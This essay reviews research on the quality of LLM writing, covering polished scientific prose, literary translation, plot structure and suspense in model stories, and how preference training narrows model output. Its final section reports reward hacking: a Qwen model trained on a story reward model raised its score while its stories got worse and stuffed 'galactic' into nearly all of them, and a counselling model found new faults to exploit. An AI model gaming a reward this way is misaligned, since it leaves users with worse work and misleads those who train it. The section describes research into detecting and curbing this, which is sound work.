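Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, ran a pilot with a stronger result for polishing. They took 3,000 passages from 2022 papers on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They had GPT-3.5-turbo polish each one, using prompts that colleagues and students said they used on their own drafts, such as "Please polish the following text". Twenty researchers in the field then compared 200 unlabeled pairs of original and polished passages, with two researchers judging each pair. On the scale below, 2 is a strong preference for the polished passage, −2 a strong preference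 for the original, and 0 no preference.

| Quality | What the researchers meant by it | Average preference | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | The passage is easy to understand | 0.44 | Yes |
| Excitement | It engages the reader's interest | 0.25 | Yes |
| Authenticity | The author seems genuine, and the reader feels a connection | 0.12 | Yes, but the effect is small |
| Trustworthiness | The arguments seem reliable and credible | 0.08 | No, though narrowly |

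If every preference had been slight, the average of 0.44 for clarity would mean that 72 ratings in 100 favoured the polished passage, and the average of 0.08 for trust would mean 54 in 100. Polishing therefore made the passages noticeably clearer to these readers but hardly changed how much they trusted them.

The study's design helped the model somewhat. Many of the prompts asked for clearer text, so a gain in clarity is unsurprising. Miletić and Falk also chose the 200 pairs by hand from the 300 that differed most, and left out those with obvious model errors. In practice, a scientist who polishes a draft with a model may not catch every error.

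GPT-3.5-turbo's versions were clearer than the originals without using plainer words. Their words were longer and their vocabulary was less varied. In published papers, "utilize" became more common relative to "use" after ChatGPT's release, as did "subsequently" relative to "then". Specialists who see "utilize" every day probably don't slow down for it.

More surprisingly, Miletić and Falk's readers, who saw no labels, found the polished passages slightly more authentic, although some clearly favoured the originals. In the experiments with labels, readers found a text less authentic when they believed that AI had written it. The five readers Miletić and Falk interviewed afterwards had generally negative opinions of LLM writing, even though the ratings as a whole favoured it.

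### New text from a person's facts

In several blind tests, models wrote the whole text from material that people supplied. In *Perceived quality of AI-generated and human-written news*, the Chinese model DeepSeek wrote its own versions of real news reports after being given the who, what, when, where and why of each. The 140 journalism students rated DeepSeek's versions higher overall, with a small gain in readability and better scores for headlines, coverage and sentence structure, but not for factual accuracy or use of sources. The human reports attributed information to sources more often, averaging 1.5 times per article against 0.25 for the AI versions in China, and 2.25 against 1.25 in Vietnam.

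Chinese students strongly favoured the AI articles, while Vietnamese students rated the AI and human articles about equally. The researchers suggest cultural reasons, but each country's students read only four pairs of articles, in their own language, so the difference could come from the articles instead.

*ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) covers medical writing. Cochrane publishes reviews of medical evidence, each with a summary for people without medical training. GPT-4o wrote new summaries of 18 reviews from their abstracts. Assessors who didn't know the source gave GPT-4o's summaries a median of 10 out of 10 for readability and the published ones 8. They thought 64% of GPT-4o's summaries were fit to submit, compared with 36% of the published ones. There were only 13 assessors,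 and two of the study's co-authors, who belong to a Cochrane editorial group, made half of the 144 assessments. The human summaries were also a weak standard, since earlier research had found that most Cochrane summaries are too hard for their intended readers.

The advantage shrinks when the human texts are stronger. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, used abstracts from 45 papers at leading computer science conferences. They gave 297 people with a background in the subject either the original abstracts or GPT-4o's versions to edit, and offered a bonus for abstracts that reviewers accepted. The reviewers accepted both kinds about equally often. People who didn't know the source changed GPT-4o's abstracts less than the originals, often because they found them more readable.

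Science writing has to be accurate as well as readable. According to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee analysed almost 5,000 summaries by ten LLMs and found inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases. Readers who haven't seen the paper can't notice this, and may well enjoy an overstated finding more than a hedged one. People who know the material can be harder to please. CASW's *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?* reports that the press office of the journal *Science* spent a year testing whether ChatGPT Plus could write its research briefs, and concluded that the results fell short of its standards. But these were professional writers judging a tool that might do part of their job, against a particular house style, so their conclusion is weak evidence of what the public would enjoy.

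### What polishing does to a writer's voice

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* gives the clearest evidence that polishing changes more than the surface. In 2021, 86 university students wrote essays on self-driving cars and revised them after comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students' revisions changed the mix of nouns, pronouns and other parts of speech by less than 5%. The models' general revisions cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and added many more adjectives. The models' revisions also moved the essays in a common direction, while the students' revisions went in different directions.

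One student wrote that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked only to fix the grammar, changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and kept the conclusion. The new sentence is grammatical, but its reason contradicts its conclusion.

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited drafts written by an LLM. Their edits moved the drafts towards their own style, but the results were still closer to the LLM's style than to what the same people wrote unaided. The edited drafts also varied less from one another than the unaided writing did.

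Whether readers mind is less clear. In Miletić and Falk's pilot, they rated the polished passages no worse for authenticity. But readers comparing two versions of a stranger's paragraph don't know how the stranger usually writes. This may not matter much in a scientific paper. Readers of novels usually care more about voice, so literary translation is a harder test.

### Thirty pages of a translated novel

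For *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (2026), Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues used 15 recent novels, five each in French, Polish and Japanese, whose professional English translations appeared in 2025 or 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 prepared guidelines for each book's terms and tone. GPT-5.4 translated the text in pieces, both models reviewed the drafts, and weak passages were revised. These models are much newer than those in most of the fiction experiments, and they had far more elaborate instructions than a casual user would give.

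The researchers hired 15 people who read between 12 and 120 books a year. Each read roughly the first 8,000 words of two novels in both translations, which were unlabeled. They preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons, which is too few to rule out chance. At least a day later, they compared the same texts in pieces of about 300 words and marked good and poor phrases. This time they preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 comparisons, a statistically clear result.

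The human translation won 63% of the first comparisons and 68% of the second. The preference was about as strong in both tests, and the second had many more judgements, so the results don't show that the difference appears only under close reading.

People were moderately or strongly willing to continue reading 54% of the time after an AI translation and 66% of the time after a human one, a difference that could be due to chance. The human translations scored clearly higher for smoothness and for being acceptable as published books.

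Readers chose the human version 19 times, citing its smoothness in 15 cases and how easy it was to follow in eight. Their most common complaint about the AI translations was sentence structure. In the opening of Wiesław Myśliwski's *Needle's Eye*, the AI version has a man whose "legs refuse obedience" and whose eyes "no longer come together in seeing". In Bill Johnson's translation, the legs "won't do what they're told to" and the eyes "can't make out the world". Readers who chose the AI version said more often that they enjoyed it or that it drew them in, and some found its vocabulary richer.

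These results are evidence against the idea that a model writes well once a person has supplied the substance. The novelists had supplied the plots, characters and images, and readers still preferred the human translations, mostly for their fluency and clarity, the same qualities that model polishing had improved in scientific prose. One likely reason is that a model has to write every English sentence itself when it translates, rather than revising someone else's, and it can stay too close to the original, as it seems to have done with Myśliwski. The human writers were also much better, because professional translators write prose for a living, while many scientists have had no training in it. A useful test would be to have a model polish a professional's finished translation and see whether readers preferred the result.

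There is less evidence that the AI translations lost the author's voice. Readers praised the human versions for immersion in 12 of 30 comments and the AI versions in five, and one reader credited a human translation with "having soul". But the difference in their ratings of how well each version supported immersion was not statistically clear.

The AI translations were also uneven. At least a tenth of the words were marked as poor in 42% of the AI pieces, compared with 12% of the human ones. Asano and Bastos found roughly the reverse with Japanese story endings, where AI versions edited by a writer were more consistent. Preferences also varied by book. Readers chose the AI version in only 4% of the pieces of one novel but in 88% of those of another, *Hooked*, where both readers preferred it, which suggests that some published translations are weak enough for a model to do better.

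Readers identified the AI version in only 17 of 30 pairs, little better than guessing, and in 28 of the 30 they believed the version they preferred was the human one. Some may have liked a version better because they had already decided it was human. Others probably assumed that the version they liked better was human.

Models may also do best in English. Ferstler and colleagues ran a small follow-up with two books, one translated from Japanese into Spanish, French and Polish, and the other from Polish into Japanese. Five native speakers preferred the human version in 103 of 111 pieces, and four of them correctly identified the machine's version. One Polish reader was certain which version was the machine's after about a tenth of the text. The AI also wrote "posthumous press articles" in Polish where the human translator used the word for "obituary". Five readers are too few for a firm conclusion,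 but the gap was much wider than in English.

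## How model stories are built, and whether that makes them duller

In the translation experiment, the novelists had already decided what happens, in what order, and how much the reader knows at each point. A model that writes a story from a short request has to make these choices itself. Most of the faults critics list are in individual sentences, which an editor can fix one at a time. A dull plot is harder to fix, and it probably matters more the longer someone reads.

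### Ten thousand stories, each written six times

Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) compared the plots of human and model stories in *StoryScope*. They took 10,272 short stories from Books3, a collection of pirated e-books, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn each one into a writing prompt with a target length. Five models then wrote a story from every prompt: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. With the originals, this made 61,608 stories, averaging about 4,750 words. Most of the texts in the reader experiments were a tenth of that length or less.

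The researchers then needed a way to describe a plot without its prose. They did this in four steps.

1. GPT-5.1 filled in a standard form for each of 600 stories, with fields for characters, events, order of telling and so on.
2. It compared the six versions of each story and proposed questions on which they differed, such as how often a story jumps in time. Merging duplicates left 304 questions.
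3. Gemini 3 Flash read every story and answered all the questions.
4. The researchers dropped 47 questions that touched on style. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, to tell from the other 257 answers whether a person or a model had written the story.

On stories held back from training, the classifier reached a macro-F1 of 93.2%. F1 combines two measures. For human stories, precision is the share of stories labelled human that people really wrote, and recall is the share of people's stories that got this label. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for human stories and the F1 for model stories, which here were 0.886 and 0.978:

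(0.886 + 0.978) ÷ 2 = 0.932

Accuracy would be misleading because there were five model stories for every human one. A program that always answered "model" would be right 83% of the time, but its F1 for human stories would be 0 and its macro-F1 only about 45%.

Classifiers that worked from the words themselves did better still, at 99.7% or more, so model stories are easier to detect by their wording than by their plots. But the plots differ even when the wording is ignored. The researchers also had Gemini edit 278 of its own stories to remove the clichés, purple prose and other faults that professional writers had labelled in model text. The plot-based classifier's score on these stories fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%.

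### Four differences in the plots

The table gives four of the traits that separated the two groups most reliably. The detective and the neighbour are invented examples.

| Trait | Example | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| The narrator comments on the theme | A story about a death ends with the narrator explaining what the mourner has learned | 52% | 77% |
| There are no subplots | A detective solves a case, and nothing else happens in the detective's life | 57% | 79% |
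| The story jumps in time (scale of 1 to 5) | A mystery opens at the funeral and goes back through the decades, where a simpler one would run from first clue to solution | 2.40 | 2.12 |
| A surprise changes the meaning of earlier scenes (scale of 1 to 5) | A kind neighbour turns out to have sent the threatening letters, so all the earlier visits look different | 3.28 | 2.95 |

Models also ended more of their stories with a character coming to understand or accept something (47% against 27%). In GPT-4o's story about the father with the toy lion, for example, the father decides at the end to change himself. Human stories more often had a protagonist whose choices were morally mixed (59% against 38%).

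Some of these tendencies are slight. More than half of the human stories also had no subplots and a narrator who commented on the theme, and the gap for time jumps is about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The classifier does well because it adds up many small differences, most of which a reader of one story would probably miss.

The prompts may explain part of the gap in stated themes. Gemini had to convey each story's "essence / theme / style" in the prompt it wrote, so the models were given a theme. One prompt calls for a story in which a bone specialist joins a police investigation, "forever altering her perspective on the living and the dead". A model following this prompt will probably include that change and may well state it outright, whereas the original author had no such instruction.

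Length is another possible confound. Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi averaged about 3,000 words when the prompts asked for about 6,200, and a shorter story has less room for a subplot. Russell and colleagues retested the classifier on human and model stories of similar length, and its score stayed at 93.2%, so it was not mainly detecting length. They did not recalculate the gap for each trait on these stories.

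### How unusual each story is

The researchers also measured how rare each story's combination of traits was. They took its average distance from the 25 stories most like it and converted this to a percentile. Human stories averaged the 71st percentile for rarity, and model stories the 49th. For 58% of the prompts, the human story was the rarest of the six, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

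The two groups overlap a good deal. The rarest 1% of test stories included 42 by humans and 41 by models, although there were five times as many model stories. The score also favours human stories somewhat. Five in every six stories in the collection came from models, so a model story would have more similar stories in the collection than a human story would, even if both groups were equally varied. Measuring how far stories lie from the average of their own source avoids this problem. By that measure, human stories were about a fifth more spread out than a single model's.

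Even this comparison sets many authors against one model at a time, and a hundred stories by one novelist might also cluster. Claude's stories built up the least, GPT's relied on gossip to move the plot, and Gemini's had the tidiest endings. But the five models were closer to one another than any of them was to the human stories, so a reader who switches models would gain less variety than one who switches authors.

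### Who labelled the stories

The researchers asked whether human and model stories differ, not whether people like one kind more. Jenna Russell told 404 Media that the team wanted to see how close it could get to ordinary AI detection using plot alone. The article's headline, *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*, turned this into a judgement of quality. A story with one plot line told in order may be dull, but so may one with six subplots, and many much-loved fairy tales have a single plot and a stated moral.

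The labels came from a language model, Gemini. Two people checked its answers to 240 questions about 12 stories. Their agreement with Gemini averaged a kappa of 0.84, higher than their agreement with each other (0.74). That is reassuring, but 12 stories is a very small sample of more than 61,000. Gemini was also given the full prose, so a story's style could have influenced its answers about the plot.

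Payam (2026) audited these measures in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, published that November. Payam answered 14 of the questions again for 400 of the model stories, without seeing the prompts, the names of the models or Gemini's answers, and then compared the two sets of answers for 200 of those stories.

| Question | Same answer |
|---|---|
| Is the story in the first, second or third person? | 85.5% |
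| Is there one clear climax? | 79.5% |
| How much does the story jump in time? | 62.0% |
| How fully does the ending close the story? | 34.5% |
| How explicit are the links between cause and effect? | 29.0% |
| How much does the story withhold? | 27.6% |

Agreement averaged about 49% over all 14 questions. It was about 86% in the check by Russell and colleagues, though they counted agreement somewhat differently.

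Payam was mainly interested in how alike the models' stories are, and used an index for this:

(distance with similar prompts − distance with the same prompt) ÷ distance with similar prompts

An index of 0 means that two models' stories are no closer when they share a prompt than when their prompts are only similar, and an index of 0.4 means they are 40% closer. In the sample that Payam relabelled, the index was 0.38 with Gemini's answers and 0.19 with Payam's. On a scale from 0 to 1, two models' stories from the same prompt were 0.14 apart by Gemini's answers and 0.32 apart by Payam's. So some of the sameness in model stories may come from how Gemini labels them. The prompt explains some of the rest, because the index fell as Payam compared more similar prompts.

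The audit also has limits. Payam was the only annotator, started from labels that an AI had suggested, and did not keep a full record of the coding. The comparison doesn't show whose answers are right. It also includes no human stories and no question about stated themes, so it doesn't test the gap between human and model stories. If Gemini's answers were mostly noise, the classifier could not have separated the two groups so well. But the answers about withholding and closure, which bear most directly on suspense, were among the least reliable.

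### Guessing the ending

*Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures suspense by how hard a story's ending is to predict, rather than by having a model rate it. At almost every sentence, a Qwen model reads the text so far and writes 100 guesses at the ending, and a smaller Qwen model checks each guess against what really follows. The score at that point is the share of wrong guesses. John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", in which a man walks a woman home and she invites him up to her apartment, still scored 0.45 after 91% of the text.

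| Stories | Whole story | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| The New Yorker | 0.765 | 0.607 |
| Amateur writers, selected | 0.693 | 0.311 |
| Amateur writers, unselected | 0.656 | 0.375 |
| Ten leading models | 0.630 | 0.215 |

The models' stories were only slightly more predictable overall than the unselected amateurs', but the gap widened towards the end. In the last fifth of a model's story, nearly four guesses in five were right. After each peak in uncertainty, New Yorker stories kept 52% of it over the next ten sentences, compared with 23% for the models' stories.

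One weakness is that a language model makes the guesses, and it may find another model's endings easy to predict because it would have written something similar. A person might be less sure. Unpredictability is also not the same as quality. "The Fellow" by Joy Williams, another New Yorker story, scored 0.403, well below the average for models, because little happens in it. Still, each small revelation briefly changes what the ending might be.

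Sui and colleagues had five expert annotators rate how well six stories sustained tension. The ratings followed the metric fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.657, but with only six stories, a correlation at least that high would arise by chance about one time in eleven. All six stories were also generated, so the ratings can't confirm that people find New Yorker stories more tense. When the researchers gave a model a detailed plan of what to withhold and when, the gap between its stories and The New Yorker's shrank by about half.

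### Mysteries that models close

Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, found a similar weakness in opening chapters and offer a reason for it. They work at Pageshift Entertainment, which trained its own fiction model from a fairly small base model and about 6,000 out-of-copyright books. They summarized every scene, every chapter and the whole of each book. They then trained the model to work in the opposite direction, from a short request to a plan of the book, then to chapter plans, and finally to the book's original text.

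They gave this model and several assistants 360 requests for books and ran seven tests on the first chapters. A language model picked out features of each chapter, such as goals and unanswered questions, and fixed rules determined whether the chapter passed. On the "Mystery remains unresolved" test, 32.2% of the chapters by the company's model passed, compared with 7.2% for GPT-5.5 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.8.

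They hypothesize that assistants learn the wrong habits for fiction. Developers train them to answer questions, clear up uncertainty and be honest, whereas a novelist holds back answers and writes characters who lie or misunderstand. A model with strong assistant habits would then explain a secret as soon as it came up. The results fit this hypothesis fairly well. Claude did better than the company's model at making the opening situation clear and keeping the point of view steady, both of which an assistant's training might encourage.

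One reason to be careful with the result is that the company built the winning model and designed the tests. Another is that the mystery test is narrower than its name suggests. To pass, a chapter must raise a concrete question about the plot, a character's goal, the stakes or the rules of its world within its first twelve paragraphs, and a follow-up question must come no more than two paragraphs later. A chapter could pass even if it answered everything in paragraph 15, but would fail if its only mystery was an odd silence that nobody asked about. The study also includes no chapters by human novelists, so we don't know whether 32% is high or low for a published book.

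DeepSeek V4 Pro is also an assistant, yet it passed the mystery test 15.9% of the time, about twice as often as GPT-5.5. The company's model came first on four of the seven tests against GPT-5.5 and Claude, but on only three once Zierstek and colleagues included open models such as DeepSeek and Kimi K2.6.

The comparison can't isolate the cause either, because the company's model differs from the assistants in several ways. It learned from old novels, plans before it writes, and never went through the usual post-training. Old novels may have more characters and narrators who ask questions aloud. A cleaner test would train two copies of one base model on the same novels, put one through assistant training first, and compare how much their chapters reveal.

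### What happens over a whole book

Length makes structural problems worse. Zierstek and colleagues scored how closely each chapter of a generated book followed its own plan. The first chapter scored 73% and the last one they evaluated 51%, with some in between as low as 37%. If a book ran long enough, the model began to repeat itself and could not recover. This model did best at leaving a mystery open in chapter one, but it can't be relied on to reach the chapter that solves it. The leading assistants are much larger and may hold up better over a whole book.

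No published experiment seems to have asked readers of long fiction whether they mind any of this. *From Personas to Plot* (2026) comes close in length, with generated stories of 20 and 100 pages. But language models scored the stories, and people only checked whether a sample of the scores and comments was justified.

Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, explain why such tests are rare. They studied how suspense and humour rise and fall, and found that an unguided model tends to put a punchline in nearly every passage. In one routine, a comedian complaining about a new way of teaching arithmetic spends one passage on set-up and tells the joke in the next, about a guest who knocks at the front door and is told to walk round to the back. The model's version has a joke in both passages. They wanted to ask people which versions they preferred, but readers disagreed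 so widely that a reliable answer would have been too expensive to get. Instead, they had a language model estimate readers' responses, after checking its estimates against the ratings of ten people. General readers had disagreed almost as much in the experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon.

The existing reader evidence is indirect, and some of it points the other way. ChatGPT's stated themes did not put off Sears and Weisberg's readers, at least in a single short story. The translation experiment used much longer texts, but a model did not build their plots. My best guess is that over three hundred pages, early endings and missing suspense reduce enjoyment more than stated themes do.

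Researchers could test this directly without generating a whole novel. They could take a long human story with a late revelation, have a writer prepare a second version that reveals the secret early, and compare how many people finish each. Similar tests with a subplot or a flashback would show which of these traits readers care about.

Many long books made with AI won't show these traits in a pure form. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a model could not yet balance quality, theme and plot over thousands of words by itself. But they also point out that human novelists work in pieces, and that people already use tools such as Sudowrite to assemble books from short generated passages. A person may have chosen the plot of such a book and decided what to hold back, and the model may have written only the sentences.

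## Whether training makes the prose bland

People who use models from several companies keep seeing the same upbeat voice and tidy endings. One explanation is that the models can write much better but post-training hides that ability.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who was generating fiction with GPT-3 in 2020, agrees with the critics in *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?* that chatbot prose is awful, and compares its constant statement and negation to a metronome. But Branwen argues that a sample of text can prove only that a model has an ability, not that it lacks one. A dull story from ChatGPT therefore sets a lower bound on how well the underlying model can write, and the model may be capable of far better.

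Branwen points out that GPT-3's fiction from 2020 still reads well, although GPT-4 is much better at programming. Early versions of ChatGPT also kept rhyming when people asked for unrhymed poems. A model trained on so much unrhymed verse could surely write some, so its later training probably steered it away from doing so.

The logic is sound, but the argument needs positive evidence, because a dull story is compatible with both hidden talent and no talent. Branwen also describes the damage as deliberate, whereas Nathan Lambert, the Olmo developer who writes Interconnects, blames side effects of training. Developers balance style against helpfulness, clarity and honesty, and style is the hardest of these to measure. They combine the preferences of many users, which removes quirks. They also often pay raters per task, so a rich answer that takes longer to read earns the rater less per hour.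 Lambert thinks base models show that great writing is possible, but says they are far from reliable.

### How preference training narrows a model's output

A reward model scores each answer, and the difference between two scores predicts how often people would pick one answer over the other. If answer A scores d points more than answer B, the predicted share of people who pick A is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), which is 50% for equal scores and 73% for a 1-point lead.

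Developers then adjust the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. This adjustment maximises

average reward − β × drift

where drift is the average, over the texts the new model writes, of log(new probability ÷ old probability). The number β sets how heavily drift counts. At the best balance, making any text slightly more likely gains as much reward as it costs in penalty, apart from a constant that is the same for every text. So the reward equals β × log(new probability ÷ old probability) plus that constant, and rearranging gives

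new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β).

The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

In Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, the typical range for β is 0.01 to 0.1. Dividing by such a small number multiplies every difference in reward by 10 to 100 before the exponential makes it larger still. Suppose that a model writes a certain type of story, say one where an old craftsman teaches a lonely child, once in a thousand attempts. The reward model gives this type 1 point more than all other stories, which score alike, and β is 0.1. The weights are then

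craftsman stories: 0.001 × exp(10) ≈ 22.0
all other stories: 0.999 × exp(0) ≈ 1.0

and the craftsman's share is 22.0 ÷ 23.0, or about 96%. A type that raters would pass over in 27% of comparisons has taken over almost completely. The effect depends sharply on the size of the lead:

| Lead in reward | Raters who prefer the type | Its share before training | Its share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
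| 0.2 | 55% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.1% | 13% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.1% | 96% |

The same arithmetic works against a story that divides its readers, because a minority who prefer it have almost no influence on the result. If a quarter of raters prefer the story to the alternative, its odds are 1 to 3. At β = 0.1 the formula raises those odds to the tenth power, and the story becomes about 59,000 times rarer relative to the alternative.

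These figures describe the ideal end point. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, and real stories don't all tie except for one type, so one type usually takes over less completely, but the direction is the same. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms that a person likes about equally. The ideal model would still use the slightly preferred word nearly every time.

They also trained a small Mistral model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which in theory gives the same result as training with a separate reward model, without needing one. When they asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, the model kept writing about a Dr. Amelia and her ailing father. Raising the temperature to 1.4 varied the names but also produced strings that weren't words. Temperature acts on one token at a time, so raising it makes bad tokens more likely as well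 as unusual plots.

To fix this, they split the penalty in two, with one setting for closeness to the old model and another for variety. In theory, a high enough variety setting makes answers appear in proportion to the raters' preferences, but in practice quality fell before that point, and a middle setting worked best. This is possibly because the raters in their data disagreed 37% of the time, and some of that disagreement was probably carelessness, which a model shouldn't copy.

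Raters also seem to like conventional text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), people tend to favour answers to which a base model already assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that predicted their preferences perfectly would pass this bias on to the language model trained with it.

This helps to explain why general readers and critics disagree. Preference training selects for what a typical rater likes in a quick comparison, and most blind experiments with general readers ask for much the same judgement, so we would expect models to do well in them. The match is only approximate, because the raters mostly compared ordinary assistant answers, not fiction. In *Generative AI mode collapse*, Branwen explains that the narrowing of outputs, known as mode collapse, persists because it shows only across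 many outputs, while training improves the default answer that every user sees.

### Elias in the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno (2026) show the extent of this narrowing in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* They used four small, current models, each from a different developer: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. They gave each model five bare requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times per request, for a total of 20,000 stories.

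Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. The words were three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven occupations (including keeper, clockmaker and librarian) and "lighthouse", which appeared in 51.2% of the stories. Claude gave 56% of its stories the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Hamilton and Mimno checked the obvious explanation, that the models had read many stories about lighthouses, against published novels and the public training data of OLMo 3. The figures are occurrences per million words.

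| Word | Published novels | Web fiction used in pretraining | Stories used in post-training | Stories the models wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |

"Elias" is about 900 times as common in the models' stories as in novels. The post-training data is closer to the models' stories, but only about 3,000 of its 78,958 stories, or 3.8%, contain any of the 11 words. The share rises with each stage of post-training, from 3.0% in the example answers to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the data for the final reinforcement learning.

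The formula shows how a small share could grow so large. Suppose a model begins by writing such stories 3% of the time, as its example answers would suggest. With β at 0.1, a reward lead of 0.55 would raise that share to 88%, although a lead of that size means raters pick such stories in only 63% of comparisons. The 0.55 lead is hypothetical, since nobody has measured the actual one.

The study leaves open whether preference training makes models favour lighthouses. Each item of preference data pairs an accepted text with a rejected one, and Hamilton and Mimno counted words only in the accepted texts. If lighthouses are just as common in the rejected texts, training on those pairs would not make a model favour them. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that models write about lighthouses because the subject is safe. Much of the other fiction in OLMo's post-training data is fan fiction about copyrighted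 characters or has adult content, and a model trained to avoid both might default to a harmless old man by the sea. That would explain why the stories are harmless but not why they feature lighthouses, since a bakery is just as harmless and "baker" appears far less often than "keeper".

The study also doesn't explain why four companies' models share the habit, because only OLMo's data is public. The companies may have used some of the same public preference data. Branwen suggests another explanation, that newer models pick up ChatGPT's habits even without the same post-training because its text is now all over the web and in many training sets.

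Models also keep repeating character names when the ones they use most are banned. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages. By default, two characters drawn at random had a 7.3% chance of sharing a name. When the researchers banned the most common names, the models repeated other names instead, and the proportion of names used by real people fell by more than half.

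A different method worked much better. The model first wrote a story with blanks for the names, then proposed several sets of names and stated how well each set fitted. A program chose among the sets with a weight of

stated probability × exp(−λ × how common the names already are)

where λ sets how strongly it avoids common names. This has the same form as the training formula, except that popularity now counts against a choice. The chance of a shared name fell to 0.4%, and the names stayed about as realistic as before. So the models could supply plenty of plausible names, which supports Branwen's view for this one small skill. A name is an easy thing to swap, though, and the method does nothing for a plot.

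### One model at four stages

If post-training suppresses a model's ability to write well, an earlier version of the same model should write better. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, compared four versions of OLMo 32B: the base model, the model after training on example answers, the model after DPO, and the final model after reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. They gave each version the first 40% to 90% of a human-written story and had it write the rest. Most of the stories (3,023) came from The New Yorker, and the others came from writing workshops and a free self-publishing site.

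The researchers used one program to label the main emotion of each sentence and others to measure changes in topic and style. The results for The New Yorker's stories follow.

| Measure | Human endings | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences showing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |
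| Unevenness of the jumps between topics | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| Variety of style between stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

The fourth measure is high when a story stays on one subject for a while and then changes abruptly, and low when it moves on in even steps. Most of the narrowing happened by the end of DPO, and the last stage added little. In three other model families, the base and final versions differed in the same direction on emotion and topic.

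These results support the claim that post-training flattens fiction, but they give less support to the idea that it hides a good writer. The base model was further from the human writers on conflict than the final model was, and its style varied six times as much as theirs from one story to the next. Post-training reduced that variation to below the human level. One could see this as ordinary editing, since editors also cut excess emotion. Li and colleagues reply that The New Yorker's stories are professionally edited and are the ones the final model's endings resemble least.

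The base model received only the raw opening, while the others also received instructions, so part of the first change may come from the prompt. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to read the endings, and a reader might well prefer the final model's calm endings to the base model's, which had conflict in every second sentence.

### Faults that a reward model misses

The effects described so far would occur even if the reward model were accurate. But it makes mistakes, and a language model trained on its scores for long enough will learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model's scores rise but its answers don't get better.

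In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained a Qwen model for 200 steps to score well on a reward model built from human preferences over stories. The reward kept rising, but the stories' scores on a separate fiction benchmark, graded out of 100 by a language model, peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

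Their remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties during training. Every five steps, another language model reads 32 recent stories with their scores, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to like, and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller model then checks each new story against the list. The training reward becomes

reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties the story triggers.

The method drops a penalty from the list when no story in a check triggers it. With this method, the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5.

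Critics of model fiction would recognise the fifteen faults on the list. They include dialogue that sounds deep but goes in circles, sentimental epilogues that run on, sceptics who change their minds at once, and a late twist that reveals someone's secret heroism. Several concern padding. The model that wrote the penalties judged that the training was rewarding each of these faults.

The main weakness is that one model, GLM 5.2, both wrote the penalties and scored the benchmark, so the 5.7-point gain may partly reflect its own biases. In a parallel experiment on mental-health counselling, two other models also scored the replies, and their scores agreed with GLM 5.2's. The researchers report no such check for the stories, and no human readers took part. In the counselling experiment, they also retrained the reward model on about 15,000 pairs that targeted the faults, but the model trained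 with it mostly found new faults to exploit, much as new favourite names had replaced the banned ones.

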